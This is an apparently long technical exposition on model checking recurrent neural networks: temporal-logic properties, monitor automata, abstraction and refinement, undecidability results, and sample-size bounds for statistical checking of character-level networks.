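Katoen assumes that a system never stops, so every trace is infinite. Generated text does stop, and there are two common ways to handle this.

One way to apply LTL to a text that ends is to add a final state that repeats forever and in which the proposition "ended" is true. Another is to use a version of LTL for finite traces, in which the analyst has to decide what "next" means at the last step. Under the strong version, X q is false there because no next step exists. Under the weak version, it is true because no next step violates q. For example, if a text ends after "((", the number of open brackets, h, is 2 at the last step, so G(h ≥ 2 → X(h ≥ 1)) fails under the strong version and holds under the weak one. The weak version is usually the intended one for a safety property. An analyst who adds a final state faces a similar choice, because they have to decide what h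 is in that state.

An ending can also turn a liveness property into a safety property. "Every bracket is eventually closed" has no bad prefix if the text can always continue. Once the model writes its end-of-sequence token, however, the matter is settled. The requirement becomes

$$G(\text{ended} \rightarrow h = 0),$$

and the text "(()" followed by the token violates it. A model that keeps writing forever with a bracket open satisfies this formula, so the analyst may also want to limit the length.

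With a length limit, every requirement can be decided after finitely many steps. But the limit may cut off a text that would have closed its brackets ten tokens later, so the analyst has to decide whether a truncated text counts as "ended". A result for texts of up to 500 tokens also doesn't cover longer texts. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, by Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, therefore treats bounded and unbounded specifications as separate problems and presents a method that supports both.

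### The error state

The search in the first section looked for bad states, but a temporal property has bad prefixes instead. The standard solution is to build a second, small transition system, often called a monitor, that reads each run as it happens and records what is needed to check the property. When the monitor has read a bad prefix, it enters an error state and stays there. For the cash machine, the monitor needs three states: "no PIN yet", "PIN accepted" and "error". A payout in the first state leads to the error state.

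The monitor and the system then run side by side, which is called parallel composition. Each state of the combined system pairs one state from the monitor with one from the system. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* gives the usual rule for transitions. If a label belongs to both systems, they move together, and if it belongs to only one, that system moves while the other stays put. The original system satisfies the property exactly when no run of the combined system reaches the error state, so the analyst can again use an ordinary search for reachable states.

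The monitor must have a transition for every shared label in each of its states. If the cash machine's monitor had no "payout" transition before the PIN, the combined system could not pay out at that point. The search would find no violation, because the monitor would have prevented the behaviour it should detect.

For example, the property for the faulty capped counter is that the network never reports "no bracket is open" when one is. The monitor keeps its own count of open brackets, which is accurate up to four, and stops checking if the nesting goes deeper. It enters the error state if the network's count is 0 while the monitor's is not.

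| Input so far | Network's count | Monitor's count |
|---|---|---|
| ( | 1 | 1 |
| (( | 2 | 2 |
| ((( | 3 | 3 |
| (((( | 3 | 4 |
| (((() | 2 | 3 |
| (((()) | 1 | 2 |
| (((())) | 0 | 1: error |

There are 4 × 5 = 20 possible pairs of counts, and the search reaches only eight of them, including the starting pair (0, 0) and the error. It returns "(((()))" as the shortest counterexample. A monitor that counted only to three would have stopped checking at the fourth opening bracket, so the search would have found no error.

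*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* expresses the same kind of check in terms of languages. The specification is a DFA, and the network may accept only strings that the DFA accepts. If the capped counter accepts a string when its count ends at zero, it accepts "(((()))", which the specification rejects. Mayr, Visca and Yovine, in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe the set of such strings as the intersection of the network's language with the complement of the property. The property holds if this intersection is empty.

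A finite monitor cannot check every safety property. Slides from RWTH Aachen call a safety property "regular" if a finite automaton can recognise its bad prefixes. Correct bracket matching at unlimited depth isn't regular, because each level of nesting needs another state. Finite automata can, however, express some requirements that LTL can't, such as "the finished text contains an even number of opening brackets". A monitor can check this with two counting states and an error state.

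The more information a monitor has to store, the larger the search can become. In the worst case, the number of combined states is the number of network states times the number of monitor states, so a monitor with 200 states can make the search 200 times larger. If the network has infinitely many states, the combined system does too. Adding a monitor turns checking a temporal property into checking reachability, but it doesn't make reachability any easier to check for the network itself.

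### Six properties for recurrent networks

Vengertsev and Sherman define six properties for recurrent networks. High confidence, decisiveness, robustness and coverage are state properties, while long-term relationship and memorization are temporal. The formulas and thresholds below illustrate these properties but are not Vengertsev and Sherman's own definitions. In the formulas, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely next symbols.

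| Property | Illustrative version |
|---|---|
| High confidence | G(p₁ > 0.9) |
| Decisiveness | G(p₁ − p₂ > 0.1) |
| Robustness | G(all hidden vectors within distance ε of the current one give the same top symbol) |
| Coverage | G(the hidden vector lies in a region that the training data reached) |
| Long-term relationship | G(a quotation opens → it closes within 200 characters) |
| Memorization | G not(4 and X(8 and X(2 and X 1))) |

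**High confidence** requires the network to put most of its probability on one symbol, while **decisiveness** requires only a clear gap between the first and second choices. A network that gives its top symbol 0.5 and every other symbol at most 0.02 is decisive but not highly confident. High confidence with $p_1$ above 0.9 does imply decisiveness, because all the other symbols share less than 0.1, which leaves a gap above 0.8.

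Neither property measures whether a network's predictions are accurate. Suppose a network learns to predict brackets from a source that writes "(" with probability 0.6 and ")" with probability 0.4 at every step. A perfect predictor assigns these same probabilities, so it fails the high-confidence test in every state, although it passes the decisiveness test with a gap of 0.2. A network that gives "(" a probability of 0.95 passes both tests but underestimates how often closing brackets occur. The same problem arises in ordinary language, where many unfinished sentences have several reasonable next words.

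**Coverage** is harder to express as a state property. In software testing, it usually means the share of a program that a set of tests exercises. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) describe how researchers extended the idea to feedforward networks, using measures such as which neurons the tests activate. Such a score belongs to a set of tests, so no single state can satisfy or violate it. The version in the table instead requires each state to resemble states from training. A violation means there is less evidence about how the network behaves in that state, not that the network has made an error.

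**Long-term relationship** concerns dependencies between distant parts of a text, such as quotation marks that must come in pairs. Without a deadline, "every quotation eventually closes" is a liveness property. The limit of 200 characters makes it a safety property, because a quotation still open after 200 characters is certain to be a violation. But the limit turns a correct quotation of 300 characters into a violation, and the monitor needs about 200 states to count the characters. Checking for open quotations only when the text ends avoids both problems, but the analyst doesn't learn of a violation until then.

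**Memorization** could refer to two nearly opposite requirements. The first is that a network should retain what it has read or written. If a story's narrator is called Anna, the network shouldn't later call her Ben, which the analyst can write as G(Anna → G not Ben). The second is that a network should not reproduce private training data word for word. The formula in the table covers the second requirement for a PIN of 4821, where each digit means that the network just wrote that digit. A monitor for this formula needs five states: four for how many digits have matched so far and one for the error.

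A match in a single run still doesn't prove that the network memorized the PIN. Random digits would match 4821 at any given position about once in 10,000 attempts, and the number could also be a price. Testing whether training on the PIN made a difference requires comparing the network with one trained without it.

### Robustness compares two runs

Robustness usually means that a small change in the input doesn't change the output much. It compares two runs, one on the original input and one on the altered input. Neither run can violate robustness by itself, so robustness isn't a set of permitted traces, and ordinary LTL can't express it in general. Properties that compare several runs are called relational properties or hyperproperties.

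The version in the table looks like a state property because it alters the hidden vector directly. It is true or false of a single vector $h$, depending on whether all vectors within distance ε of $h$ give the same top symbol. However, some of those vectors may be impossible for any input to produce, so a violation may never matter in practice. The version also does not cover later steps, where the difference may grow, as Kolen warned.

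To check robustness against changes in the input, the analyst can run two copies of the network in parallel. Each state consists of both hidden vectors and the number of symbols changed so far. At each step the two copies read either the same symbol or two different ones, up to a fixed limit on the number of differences. A state is bad if the outputs differ too much, so the problem again reduces to reachability. A counterexample is a pair of input strings. To allow for inserted or deleted symbols, the analyst must also let one copy wait while the other reads.

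On the bracket counter, suppose the user may change one symbol. The property "both copies agree on whether a bracket is open" fails at once, because "(" gives 1 and ")" gives 0. The property "the two counts differ by at most 2" holds for inputs of any length. The update max(0, h + x) satisfies

$$|\max(0, h+x) - \max(0, h'+x')| \leq |h - h'| + |x - x'|.$$

When both copies read the same symbol, the last term is 0 and the difference cannot grow. The one changed symbol adds at most 2 to the difference, because $x$ is either +1 or −1. This argument covers infinitely many pairs of strings, which testing cannot do.

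No such argument is available for most networks. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* lists robustness to small input changes among the properties that no algorithm can decide for every recurrent network. The search finishes if an abstraction has finitely many states, but two copies of a system with 1,000 states have up to a million pairs of states.

Checking decisiveness can sometimes replace the second copy. Suppose the analyst knows that a small change in the input shifts each symbol's probability by at most $\delta$. If the gap between the top two symbols is more than $2\delta$, the top symbol stays the same, because its probability falls by at most $\delta$ and no other rises by more than $\delta$. A single run then also gives evidence about runs on nearby inputs. The difficult part is establishing $\delta$, which is itself a claim about pairs of runs.

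### Do the six properties measure safety?

In formal methods, a safety property is one whose violations always show up after finitely many steps. A violation doesn't have to harm anyone. For example, G(p₁ > 0.9) is a safety property, but a text generator can violate it by being unsure of the next letter, which is harmless. In their poster, Vengertsev and Sherman conclude that two networks that predict the next character satisfy the properties too rarely to count as safe. This is a reasonable judgment about the formal requirements, but it doesn't measure how much harm the networks could do.

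Most of the six properties are closer to measures of model quality than of safety. High confidence and decisiveness describe the shape of the network's predictions, and the bracket example shows that a better predictor can score worse on them. Long-term relationship measures whether the text is coherent. Robustness matters for safety when an attacker can choose the input, but a network that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly robust. Only memorization, meaning the reproduction of private data, directly describes a harm.

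A text generator could therefore satisfy all six properties and still be dangerous. It might write instructions for a weapon confidently and coherently, give the same instructions when the user rewords the request, and copy nothing word for word from its training data. A harmless network can also fail most of the six.

A property's relevance to safety also depends on what the network's output does in the world. If the output sets the dose of an insulin pump, "the dose never exceeds the limit" is a simple state property, and a violation could kill the patient. If the output opens and closes a valve, the long-term relationship between "open" and "close" also affects safety. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a proposition such as "this text is harmful", which nobody can read directly from a list of probabilities.

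### Errors in labelling the states

Even simple propositions can be wrong if the analyst reads them off the network's internal state. Suppose the analyst checks the rule that forbids a closing bracket when none is open, and uses the capped counter to decide whether one is open. On the balanced string "(((())))", the counter falls to 0 before the last symbol, so the proposition is wrong at that point and the check reports a correct final bracket as unmatched.

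A person or a classifier has to judge whether a text is harmful, and the classifier is usually another neural network. Suppose 0.1% of a model's texts are harmful, and a classifier detects 90% of these but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Among 100,000 texts, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful texts and 999 harmless ones. The measured rate of harm is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and about 8% of the flagged texts are harmful.

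If the analyst knows the classifier's error rates, they can correct the estimate. With a measured rate $m$, a detection rate $d$ and a false alarm rate $f$, the true rate is

$$r = \frac{m - f}{d - f}.$$

With the numbers above, the formula recovers the true rate of 0.1%. But when harm is rare, the result is very sensitive to $f$. If the analyst took the false alarm rate to be 1.05% instead of 1%, the formula would give about 0.04%, less than half the true rate. To reduce this error, the analyst needs more texts with reliable human labels, of the same kind as those the model writes, rather than just more texts from the model.

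The problem remains even when the search is exhaustive. If the search finds no reachable state that the classifier flags, it proves only that the classifier never raises an alarm, and the network may still produce harmful text that the classifier misses. If it does find a flagged state, the counterexample may be a false alarm. Unlike a spurious counterexample, a false alarm is text that the network really can produce, but the text is harmless. Afzal, Gupta and Akshay (2025) raise a related concern, that a result can be correct according to the specification even if a domain expert would not consider it genuine.

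It also matters when the text is judged, because a bad prefix has to stay bad however the text continues. Suppose a text begins with a false medical claim and then refutes it. A classifier run on only the first sentence would flag it, but one run on the whole text would not. If users see only finished texts, the analyst can require that no finished text is harmful. If users see the words as the model generates them, or if the output triggers actions immediately, a correction may come too late, so the analyst has to judge every partial text.

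## When does a result about the abstraction hold for the network?

The search usually runs on an abstraction, so its verdict may not apply to the network even if the analyst labels every state correctly. A safety property that holds for the abstraction also holds for the network if every finite run of the network has a matching run in the abstraction, with the same propositions true at each step. Such an abstraction is called an over-approximation, and it may also have runs that match none in the network.

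### Why safety properties carry over

If the abstraction can match every run of the network step by step, any safety property that holds for the abstraction also holds for the network. A network run that violates the property begins with a bad prefix. The matching run of the abstraction begins with the same prefix, so the abstraction violates the property too.

Baier and Katoen (2008) prove this in *Principles of Model Checking* and also show that the condition is necessary if every safety property is to carry over. The requirement "produce only finite traces that the abstraction can produce" is itself a safety property, and the abstraction trivially satisfies it. If the network has a finite trace that the abstraction lacks, the network violates this property. The analyst's own property may still carry over, but the matching argument no longer guarantees it.

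Nobody can compare infinitely many runs one by one, so the analyst compares single steps instead. Let $\alpha$ assign an abstract state to each network state $h$. Every run has a match if three conditions hold:

- $\alpha(h_0)$ is the abstraction's initial state, where $h_0$ is the network's.
- The same propositions are true in $h$ and $\alpha(h)$.
- Whenever the network moves from $h$ to $h'$ on a symbol $a$, the abstraction has a transition from $\alpha(h)$ to $\alpha(h')$ on $a$.

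The first condition matches the start of any run, and the third extends the match one step at a time. Slides from RWTH Aachen call this relation a simulation.

### Merging all depths of two or more

One abstraction of the bracket counter keeps the counts 0 and 1 as separate states and merges all higher counts into one state, "2+". The formula $\max(0, h + x)$ gives the transitions. From any count of 2 or more, an opening bracket leads to at least 3 and a closing bracket leads to at least 1.

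| State | After "(" | After ")" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2+ | 0 |
| 2+ | 2+ | 1 or 2+ |

One example is the property that a single ")" never takes the count from two or more straight to zero. A search of the merged system visits three states and finds no transition from 2+ to 0, so the property holds there. By the argument above, it also holds for the counter, which has infinitely many possible counts.

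The proof also applies to other networks whose runs the merged system matches. The faulty counter with a cap of 3 is one, because its extra transition, from 3 back to 3 on "(", stays inside 2+. The 32-bit program that gets stuck at 16,777,216 is another. The analyst can therefore ignore rounding for this property, but can't use the merged system to find the fault in the capped counter.

Now take the property that the count is zero after "(())". It holds for the counter, whose run is 0, 1, 2, 1, 0. But the merged system has three runs on this input:

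| After "(" | After "((" | After "(()" | After "(())" | Can the counter do this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2+ | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 2+ | 2+ | 1 | no |
| 1 | 2+ | 2+ | 2+ | no |

Two of the runs violate the property, so the search reports a counterexample. It is spurious because the merged system does not distinguish a count of 2 from a count of 3, and this property depends on that difference. A property can therefore fail on an over-approximation and still hold for the network.

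Liveness properties often fail on abstractions for a similar reason. If the counter reads only closing brackets, its count eventually reaches zero, but the merged system can stay in state 2+ forever. Baier and Katoen show that if a finite over-approximation matches every finite run of a network that never stops, it also matches the infinite runs. A liveness property that holds on the over-approximation therefore holds for the network too.

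If the abstraction has infinitely many states, a property can hold for it but not for the real system, even when every finite run of the system has a match in the abstraction. In one of the paper's examples, each run of the abstraction reaches a good event after $k$ steps, where $k$ is fixed at the start and can be any whole number. The real system loops forever without reaching the event. Any finite run of the loop matches the start of an abstract run with a larger $k$, but "the good event eventually happens" is true only of the abstraction.

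### Models that leave runs out

Suppose the analyst instead builds a model from every input of at most two symbols and keeps each count as its own state. The model has states 0, 1 and 2. On "(" it moves from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, and on ")" it moves from 1 to 0 or stays at 0. It has no transitions out of 2, because no input was long enough to show one.

This model is an under-approximation. All its runs, including long ones such as "()()()", are real because each state is an exact state of the counter. A check of the property "two brackets are never open at once" returns "((", which is a real violation. But the model satisfies "the depth never exceeds two", which the counter violates on "(((".

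The network can produce every run in an under-approximation, so a violation found in the model is also a violation in the network. A proof that the model is safe doesn't show that the network is safe, because the network may have a violating run that the model lacks. Testing has the same limitation, since a set of test runs is also an under-approximation. If the runs have probabilities, the analyst can at least bound the error by bounding the total probability of the missing runs.

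| Kind of model | If the property holds on the model | If the property fails on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Over-approximation | it holds for the network | the counterexample may be spurious |
| Under-approximation | the network may still violate it | the network violates it |
| Neither | the network may still violate it | the counterexample may be spurious |

An analyst can use both kinds of approximation on the same network. The network satisfies the property if the over-approximation does, and violates it if the under-approximation does.

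### Why clustering usually gives neither

Clustering usually gives neither kind of approximation because, as explained in the second section, merging hidden vectors adds runs and sampling omits them. Both errors occur in a very small model built from the same inputs of at most two symbols, with the counts 1 and 2 merged into one cluster, "some open". The only closing bracket observed from this cluster took the count from 1 to 0, so the model always moves from "some open" to "none open" on ")". On "(()", the model therefore has a run ending in "none open", which the counter cannot produce, and lacks the counter's real run, which ends with one bracket open.

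The analyst could therefore accept a false claim or reject a true one. The model satisfies the false claim that no bracket is ever open just after a closing one, and it violates the true claim that a bracket is still open after "(()". The model is also deterministic, so the analyst would see no sign of these errors in its structure.

More samples would reveal the missing transition here, but in general sampling cannot prove that every transition has been found. Michalenko and colleagues, who merged states of known automata to fit trained networks, therefore say only that the merged automaton accepts the network's strings with high probability. To get a true over-approximation, the analyst must calculate where every vector in a region can go, including vectors that no sample reached. The formula made this calculation easy for 2+, but it is much harder for a network with hundreds of units.

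Missing transitions are the more dangerous of the two errors because they can produce false proofs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* turns a language model's written driving instructions into a small controller and checks it in a model of traffic. The controller built from the original instructions for a left turn broke one of 15 temporal rules, and the one built after fine-tuning satisfied them all. According to the paper, this result is a guarantee only if the traffic model contains every transition that real traffic allows. Running the controller in practice can expose a missing transition, but it can't show that the traffic model is complete.

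### Replaying a counterexample and refining the model

A false alarm is easier to deal with, because the analyst can run the network on the counterexample's input and see what happens. This is the basis of counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a method by Clarke and colleagues that *Detecting Spurious Counterexamples Efficiently in Abstract Model Checking* (2011) describes as a loop:

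1. Search the abstraction. If the property holds, stop.
2. Otherwise, check whether the original system can produce the counterexample.
3. If it can, report a real violation.
4. If it can't, refine the abstraction to rule out the counterexample and return to step 1.

To refine the abstraction, the analyst has to find where the counterexample departs from the network. Take the spurious run 0, 1, 2+, 2+, 1 on "(())". The counter first enters 2+ with a count of exactly 2, but only a count of 3 or more can stay in 2+ after a closing bracket. The first 2+ is what *Making Abstraction Refinement Efficient in Model Checking* (2010) calls a failure state. The run can reach some of the concrete states in it and continue from others, but no concrete state is in both groups.

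Splitting 2+ into "2" and "3+" removes the false alarm for "(())". A closing bracket now always leads from 2 to 1, so the string has only one run, which ends at zero. But "((()))" raises the same false alarm at 3+, and an analyst who checks more deeply nested strings has to split the last state again each time.

A larger network has many possible places to split. The abstraction in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) merges neurons rather than hidden vectors. After a spurious counterexample, the algorithm splits off the original neuron whose merging most changed the signal along a connection.

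*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) instead splits regions of a trained recurrent network's hidden space. The algorithm uses a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to draw a boundary around one hidden vector and others that behave like it. Each split adds exactly one state, whereas halving the range of every hidden unit would multiply the number of regions.

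If a property is about probabilities, a counterexample is a set of runs whose total probability is too high. Each run may be real even if the total is wrong, so replaying one run isn't enough to check the counterexample. *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (2016) therefore uses a statistical test to decide whether the counterexample is spurious. If it is, the algorithm refines the model at the transition whose learned probability differs most from a separate estimate.

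The loop may take too long, even if it is certain to end. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) points out that enough refinements restore the original network, so the loop must end, but it is useful only if it reaches an answer before then. For a recurrent network with up to $2^{4096}$ hidden vectors, knowing that the loop must end is no practical help. The bracket counter's equation has infinitely many states, so no finite number of splits restores it, and the loop may never end.

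The other limitation is that a model built from samples may lack a transition that the network has. If the property holds on the model only because that transition is missing, the loop finds no counterexample, so it doesn't refine the model and stops with a false proof. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* notes that when an automaton approximates a network, the verdict "property satisfied" is only as reliable as the approximation.

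### No method works for every recurrent network

Better refinement can't remove these difficulties entirely. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* proves that no algorithm can decide a nontrivial extensional property for every recurrent network. A property is extensional if it depends only on a network's input–output behaviour, and nontrivial if some networks have it and others don't. Robustness is extensional, but running time isn't, because a fast network and a slow one can compute the same function.

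The theorem defines a recurrent network very broadly, as an "RNN machine". The machine has unlimited registers, each able to hold any natural number, and a finite list of instructions. Some instructions add vectors, multiply them by matrices or apply ReLU, all in exact fractions. Others set a register to zero, raise or lower it by one, jump to another instruction or halt. The machine may run forever.

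The counting and jumping instructions alone can carry out any computation that an ordinary program can. The proof uses this to translate programs into RNN machines and back, and then applies Rice's theorem, the corresponding result for programs. The underlying idea is a reduction from the halting problem:

1. Suppose an algorithm could decide some property P for every machine.
2. Assume that a machine that never halts lacks P (if it has P, use the opposite property), and choose a machine G that has P.
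3. For any program, build a machine that first runs the program and, if the program halts, then behaves like G.
4. The new machine has P exactly when the program halts, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives a proof that covers even plain recurrent ReLU networks, which have no jump instructions or unlimited registers. These networks have a fixed number of units and apply one formula per symbol. The proof uses probabilistic automata, which move to their next state at random. No algorithm can decide, for every such automaton, whether some string leads to an accepting state with at least a given probability.

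Bollig builds a network in which each unit holds the probability that the automaton is in one particular state. He first arranges the automaton so that only one symbol leads into each state. Unit $j$ then has the update

$$h'_j = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i p_{ji} h_i + c_j - 1\Big),$$

where $p_{ji}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ on the symbol that leads into $j$. The term $c_j$ is 1 if the network has just read that symbol and 0 otherwise. If it is 1, the last two terms cancel and the unit holds the correct new probability. If it is 0, the sum is at most 1, so the result is zero or less and ReLU returns 0.

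An output unit compares the total probability of the accepting states with the threshold. An algorithm that decided whether the network's output ever reaches one half would therefore also settle the undecidable question about the automaton. "The output stays below one half" is a state safety property, so even the simplest kind of safety property is undecidable for ordinary recurrent networks with exact arithmetic.

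The theorem about extensional properties doesn't cover questions about hidden vectors, because two networks can compute the same function with different hidden vectors. But some of these questions are undecidable too. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows this for ReLU networks that have at most four units per layer and receive their own output as their next input. No algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether some starting vector in one region ever leads to another region.

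Despite these results, an algorithm can eventually find any violation that exists by trying all inputs in order of length, provided the alphabet is finite and the analyst can check each run. But no algorithm can confirm the absence of violations for every network that has none. An analyst can still prove a property of one particular network, as the merged system allows for the bracket counter.

### Restrictions that make the question decidable

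Limiting the number of steps makes the question decidable, but answering it can still take a long time. For Bournez and colleagues' networks, the problem is NP-complete if the analyst writes the limit in unary, with one symbol per step. A violation then has a short proof that is quick to check, but all known methods for finding one take exponential time in the worst case. If the analyst writes the limit in binary, where twenty digits are enough for about a million steps, the problem is NEXP-complete, and the time needed can grow exponentially with the length of the input.

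Fixed precision also makes the question decidable, because the network then has finitely many states. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) studies whether any input makes a state space model accept. These models are recurrent language models whose hidden state changes by a linear rule at each step. With a fixed number of bits, a model that accepts at least one input accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the size of the model and the number of bits. For a common class in which each number in the hidden state has its own update, the problem is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, but all known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case.

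For the problem to be decidable, the number of bits has to stay fixed as the input grows. Alsmann and Lange prove that it is undecidable with exact arithmetic, and even when precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Logarithmic growth is enough because counting to $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ bits and a machine with two counters can simulate any program. The undecidability results therefore don't apply to a network on real hardware with fixed memory, but an exhaustive search would still take a lot of computation.

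Restricting the kind of network can also help. Networks whose units output only 0 or 1 have finitely many states, as the first section showed. Bournez and colleagues suggest considering only networks that never increase the distance between two vectors. Their construction stores a computer's memory in the digits of a single number and multiplies that number by 4 whenever it moves to the next digit, so small differences grow quickly, as in Kolen's objection. A network that never increases distances couldn't perform this multiplication. They believe that reachability within a limited number of steps would be easier for such networks than for networks in general, but they haven't proved it.

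## What did sampling the runs of character-level networks show?

A limit on the length of runs makes safety properties decidable, but the number of runs still grows exponentially with the limit. An analyst can instead draw runs at random, check each one, and use the share that satisfies the property to estimate the share among all runs. The analyst runs the network itself, not an abstraction of it, so any violation in the sample is real.

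Vengertsev and Sherman tried this on two recurrent networks and presented the results at SafeAI 2020, a workshop in New York.

### Two networks that predict the next character

Both networks read text one character at a time and predict the next character. Vengertsev and Sherman checked the four state properties and two temporal properties from the third section without merging any of the networks' states.

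To check the samples' accuracy, they also explored the state space exhaustively and compared the results. Exhaustive exploration is feasible only for short runs. With 27 characters (the letters and a space), for example, there are 19,683 strings of length 3 but about 206 trillion of length 10.

The networks satisfied the state properties better than the temporal ones. Sampling was also more efficient for state properties. Vengertsev and Sherman usually needed to explore only a small fraction of the model for these, but had to analyze up to 20% of the computations for temporal properties.

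Vengertsev and Sherman concluded that neither network was safe, because the satisfaction rates were too low. Someone has to decide what rate is high enough, and that depends on how people use the network. For example, if 0.1% of runs violate a property and the network performs a million runs a day, it produces about 1,000 violations a day.

Satisfaction rates for state and temporal properties are also hard to compare because they depend on whether the analyst counts states or runs. If 99% of states satisfy a state property and violations occur independently, only about 60% of 50-step runs satisfy it throughout ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$). A temporal property covers several steps at once, so a lower rate doesn't by itself show that the network handles order worse than single steps.

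### How many runs does an estimate need?

Radu Grosu and Scott Smolka introduced Monte Carlo model checking for LTL in 2005. Their algorithm combines the system with an automaton that recognises violations, then walks through the combined system at random until it revisits a state. The path and its loop describe one infinite run, which the algorithm checks for a violation. A recurrent network may take an enormous number of steps to repeat a hidden vector, so analysts usually limit the length of each run instead.

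In *Statistical Model Checking Meets Property-Based Testing*, Aichernig and Schumi describe the simplest way to estimate a satisfaction rate, which is to choose the number of runs in advance and calculate the share that satisfies the property. They tested a counter whose increment function does nothing 1% of the time. The faulty counter behaved like a correct one in 98.7% of 1,000 random runs.

Hoeffding's inequality shows how far such an estimate may be from the truth. Let $\gamma$ be the probability that a random run satisfies the property, and let $\hat\gamma$ be the share that does so among $N$ independent runs. For any $s > 0$, Markov's inequality gives

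$$P(\hat\gamma - \gamma \geq \varepsilon) \leq e^{-sN\varepsilon}\; E\big[e^{sN(\hat\gamma - \gamma)}\big].$$

Each run contributes either 0 or 1 to the count, and for such variables the expectation on the right is at most $e^{Ns^2/8}$. The resulting bound is smallest at $s = 4\varepsilon$, where it equals $e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. The same bound applies to underestimates, so the probability of an error of at least $\varepsilon$ in either direction is at most $2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. To keep this below a chosen level $\delta$, the analyst needs

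$$N \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and $\delta$ is 0.05, which gives 18,445 runs. Greater precision costs much more than greater confidence:

| Maximum error | Confidence | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 185 |
| 0.01 | 95% | 18,445 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 26,492 |
| 0.001 | 95% | 1,844,440 |

For the 1,000 runs of the faulty counter, the formula gives an error of up to about 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. The 98.7% result therefore supports only the claim that the true rate is above about 94.4%.

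The formula for the number of runs doesn't include the size of the state space, so a network with $2^{4096}$ possible hidden vectors needs no more runs than one with four. Each run may take longer to compute, though.

An analyst who checks several properties needs more runs. Six properties on two networks give twelve estimates. If each has a 5% chance of being too far off, the chance that at least one is too far off may be as high as 60%. Dividing $\delta$ by 12 brings that chance down to at most 5% and raises the number of runs needed per network from 18,445 to 30,869. The analyst can use the same runs for all six properties.

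Sometimes the analyst only wants to know whether the rate is above a threshold. The manual for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, gives the same formula and allows using it for this if the threshold lies outside the margin of error. For example, an estimate of 98.7% with an error of up to 1% doesn't show whether the true rate is above 98%.

A sequential test can answer such questions with fewer runs because it can stop as soon as the results are clear enough. Aichernig and Schumi used one to test whether their counter's success rate was closer to 0.95 or 0.9, with a 1% chance of error in each direction. The test keeps a running score, the logarithm of how many times more likely the results are at a rate of 0.9 than at 0.95. Each success lowers the score by about 0.054, and each failure raises it by about 0.69. The test stops in favour of 0.95 at −4.6 and in favour of 0.9 at +4.6, so it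 can end after 85 straight successes or seven straight failures.

On runs of ten commands, the test selected a success probability of 0.95. If half the commands were increments, each command would fail with probability 0.005 and a whole run would succeed with probability $0.995^{10} \approx 0.951$, which is consistent with this result.

Sampling is hard to beat even on very small networks. *AlgZoo* presents a set of small trained models, including a recurrent network with 432 parameters that finds the second-largest number in a sequence. For most of the larger models in the set, it would be a major breakthrough to use a network's internal workings to derive an estimate as accurate as one from random sampling with the same amount of computation.

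### Why percentages of the state space can mislead

The required number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the state space, so the percentage an analyst must sample falls as the space grows. The table compares 18,445 runs with the number of possible strings over a 27-character alphabet.

| String length | Possible strings | 18,445 runs as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19,683 | 94% |
| 4 | 531,441 | 3.5% |
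| 5 | 14,348,907 | 0.13% |
| 10 | about 206 trillion | 0.000000009% |

Vengertsev and Sherman's figure of 20% therefore reflects the size of the space they explored as well as the difficulty of the properties. An analyst of a larger network needn't sample 20% of its runs. For strings of length 10, that would be about 41 trillion runs, but 18,445 would still give an estimate within 0.01 of the true value. For strings of length 3, sampling has little point, because checking all 19,683 strings takes hardly any longer and gives an exact answer.

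The formula also gives the same number of runs for state and temporal properties, as long as each run either satisfies the property or violates it. But that number is for the worst case, and the number needed in practice depends on the rate at which runs satisfy the property. By the normal approximation, estimating this rate to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 9,600 runs if the true rate is 50%, but about 380 if it is 99%. If the state properties in the experiment had rates close to 100%, this could explain part of their advantage.

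Some temporal properties also apply to only a few runs. For example, a run without quotation marks doesn't test the rule that every quotation must close. If one run in 20 contains a quotation, the analyst needs about 369,000 runs to get 18,445 that test the rule. A state property such as high confidence applies at every step, so one run provides many observations. But these observations aren't independent, so the analyst can't treat them as separate runs in Hoeffding's formula.

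For these reasons, the number of runs, the margin of error and the confidence level are more useful than a percentage of the state space. Someone planning to sample another network can apply them directly, whereas a percentage helps only if that network's state space is a similar size.

### What 1,000 runs without a violation show

Suppose an analyst checks 1,000 random runs and finds no violation. If each run violates the property with probability $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{1000}$. It falls to 5% when

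$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003,$$

so the analyst can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 0.3%. More generally, the limit after $N$ clean runs is about $3/N$.

This is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson method, which calculates exact confidence limits from the binomial distribution. Zarei, Wang and Pajic (2020) used the method to check neural networks that control physical systems, including a simulated car on a hill, a two-legged robot and a magnetic levitation device. Some of the networks had several layers with several hundred neurons each. When violations are rare, the exact method gives a much tighter limit than Hoeffding's inequality, which would give an upper limit of about 3.9% on the violation rate after 1,000 runs without a violation.

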